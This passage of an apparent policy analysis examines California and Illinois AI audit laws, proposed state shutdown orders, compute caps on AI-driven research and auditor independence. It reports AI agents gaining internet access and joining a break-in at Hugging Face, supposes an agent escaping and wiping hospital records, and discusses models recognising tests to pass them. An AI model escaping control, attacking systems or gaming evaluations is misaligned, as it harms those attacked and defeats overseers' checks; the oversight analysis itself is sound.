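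Verification has a modest legal effect. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Suppose an agent escapes and wipes a hospital's records. The developer could present its audit as evidence that it took care, and the hospital could reply that the auditors never tested the agent with the access it had at the time. The audit gives the developer no immunity, and the state expressly does not endorse any model.

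The other law, AB 1405, regulates auditors more generally. From 1 January 2029, only people on a public state register may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls that companies need to comply with state law, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

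An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The digest of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. The field is so small that an auditor's next employer could easily be the company they are auditing.

Neither law adds an audit requirement to SB 53, so California has regulated who may audit AI developers but does not require developers to hire an auditor. Illinois requires the audits but keeps no register of auditors.

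### What California's governor proposed in November

Newsom issued an executive order in September that told state agencies to speed up both laws and asked four outside experts for further advice. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, comes from the Government Operations Agency. Newsom released it on 18 November, as Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced. Together with CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the announcement describes these changes:

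| | SB 53 today | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each developer writes its own framework | The state sets a baseline |
| Outside testing | Not required | Required through training, development and deployment |
| Auditors | The developer decides whether to hire any | The state licenses them and considers assigning them to companies |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 48 hours, with wider reporting |
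| Emergency shutdown | No duty to be able to do it, and no state power to order it | Developers must show they can do it, and the state can order it |
| AI systems that develop AI | No limit | The state can set a cap, and developers disclose the computing power they use |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff who manage these risks | Contractors and former employees as well |

The governor's announcement says all AI companies would have to follow the baseline, but UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays Anadolu Agency's account of the report, describes duties only for major developers. Licensed verifiers would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess companies continuously and give regulators their findings without redactions. Officials would therefore see more than they will in Illinois, and they could object to a weak threshold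 before a model is released.

#### Shutting a model down

The state could order a shutdown if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate.

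Officials would mostly use this power during an incident, because no current test of a model's propensities is likely to count as compelling evidence. They would have to hear of the incident in time. OpenAI took until 20 July to connect the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, so even with a 48-hour reporting deadline, the state might not have learned of OpenAI's part in it until 22 July, nine days after the attack ended. An order to a developer also can't stop copies of a model running on computers the developer doesn't control. Continuous outside testing would probably do more than the shutdown power to prevent a loss of control, because a verifier inside the company might have heard about the agents' first access to the internet in May.

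#### Capping AI research by AI

Recursive self-improvement means an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Wiblin, a podcast host who supports California's plan, explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state could limit this by capping the computing power a company uses for AI research done by AI systems. Wiblin considers the plan much stronger than any earlier government proposal.

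The main difficulty with a legal limit on loss-of-control risk is that officials have no instrument that measures misalignment. A cap on computing power avoids this problem because officials can count chips and the hours they run. They would still have to decide which computing counts as AI doing research. If an engineer writes a plan and an agent does the next three days of work, a company might count only part of the computing, or none of it. The cap would also be crude, because it would treat well-supervised and reckless projects alike, but a company could not meet it by loosening its own safety framework.

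#### Prospects in Sacramento and Washington

The recommendations are not law, and legislators could not introduce bills to enact them before returning on 7 December. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that safety advocates support the recommendations. OpenAI had already asked California in August to require monitoring during training. The report proposes this too, along with more intrusive measures that OpenAI's request left out.

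All of these measures may come too late. Wiblin argues that AI systems might begin to do nearly all the work of building their successors as early as the summer of 2027, and that rules have to be in place within nine months. His forecast may well be too early, but if it is even roughly right, the first audits in 2028 and a register in 2029 will come after the period he is most worried about.

Two bipartisan bills in Congress, both introduced on 23 July 2026, cover the same subjects, according to National Law Review. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and incident reports within 24 hours, and would set a uniform national standard. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to suspend their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Newsom has urged Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework or use it as "a floor, not a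 ceiling", Newsroom America reports. A uniform standard could instead replace stronger state rules with weaker ones. Wiblin thinks that Congress is unlikely to override the states soon and that a court challenge is the greater danger to California's plan.

### Promises without a law

The White House has preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

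The accord's one advantage over SB 315 is that companies can appoint auditors now instead of waiting until 2028. But the Illinois law is much firmer. It specifies what an audit report must contain, requires the company to publish the report, and lets the attorney general sue a company that doesn't have an audit done.

Voluntary commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI could give outsiders better access than the Illinois audits or California's proposals. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to be embedded in AI companies. He committed Anthropic to doing this whether or not others followed. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged OpenAI would match the commitment.

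Outsiders have usually had little time with new models. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5. An embedded evaluator could watch a model through months of training and talk to the people who run it, which no annual auditor can do. But the company can end a voluntary arrangement, and an evaluator who works beside its staff may come to share their assumptions. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in admitted worrying that companies might stop inviting outsiders in. A legal right to stay would ease that worry, and California's proposal for continuous testing could provide one if the legislature adopts it.

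### Auditing without agreed standards

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature", saying that AI auditing lacks objective standards, according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal. It warned that a register without clear standards would lead to questionable audits and distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, answered that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements".

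The comparison with accounting supports the Chamber's case more than the case for the bill. An accountant checks a company's figures against settled rules and can confirm an account balance with the bank, but nobody can look up how likely a model is to resist correction. An outside auditor assessing loss-of-control risk has the same unreliable tests as the developer and usually knows less about the model.

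A better reply starts by granting that the science is weak. A sausage maker and a meat inspector get the same reading from a thermometer, so it matters little which of them uses it. When the evidence is ambiguous, who interprets it matters much more, and a developer with a launch date has a reason to interpret it favorably.

Suppose a model is ten times riskier than a law allows, and an assessor's estimates of its risk vary around the true value with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the assessor will wrongly pass the model about 16% of the time. If a conflict of interest also makes the estimates ten times too low on average, that figure rises to 50%. Removing the conflict therefore cuts wrong approvals by about two-thirds, even with the same tests. Developers would object that the same independent assessor will also reject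 16% of models that are ten times safer than the law requires, and that the resulting delays are a real drawback.

The calculation so far leaves out the error that matters most for misalignment, which is that a model may recognise a test and behave well. Suppose this makes every estimate ten times too low, whoever runs the test. The independent assessor will then pass the dangerous model 50% of the time, compared with 84% for the assessor with a conflict of interest. Independence still helps, but a regulator could not rely on it alone to identify this model as dangerous.

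The numbers are invented, but the assessments of GPT-6 Astra show that outsiders can contribute without an agreed method. The UK AI Security Institute's test exposed a weakness that OpenAI's published tests had not shown. Apollo called its own reassuring results inconclusive, which is easier for an outsider to do because it has no product to launch.

It is less clear how independent these outsiders are. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the work continues. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR may have had no better way to read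 so many transcripts, and its report was not flattering to OpenAI. But an evaluator that can't afford its own tools depends on the company for them, even if it takes no fee.

California's proposal to have officials assign auditors would help, because an auditor who offended one company could still get work. But it would not increase the number of qualified auditors, and the state would need enough expertise to choose among them.

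The Chamber's objection is strongest against audits that certify a model is under control, since nobody can honestly certify that. It is much weaker against audits that check whether the promised tests took place, whether warnings reach people who can stop a run, and whether the company's conclusion follows from its evidence, because these checks require skill and access but no accepted measure of misalignment. Under SB 813, a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence in a lawsuit, so auditors should state prominently what their tests could not rule out.
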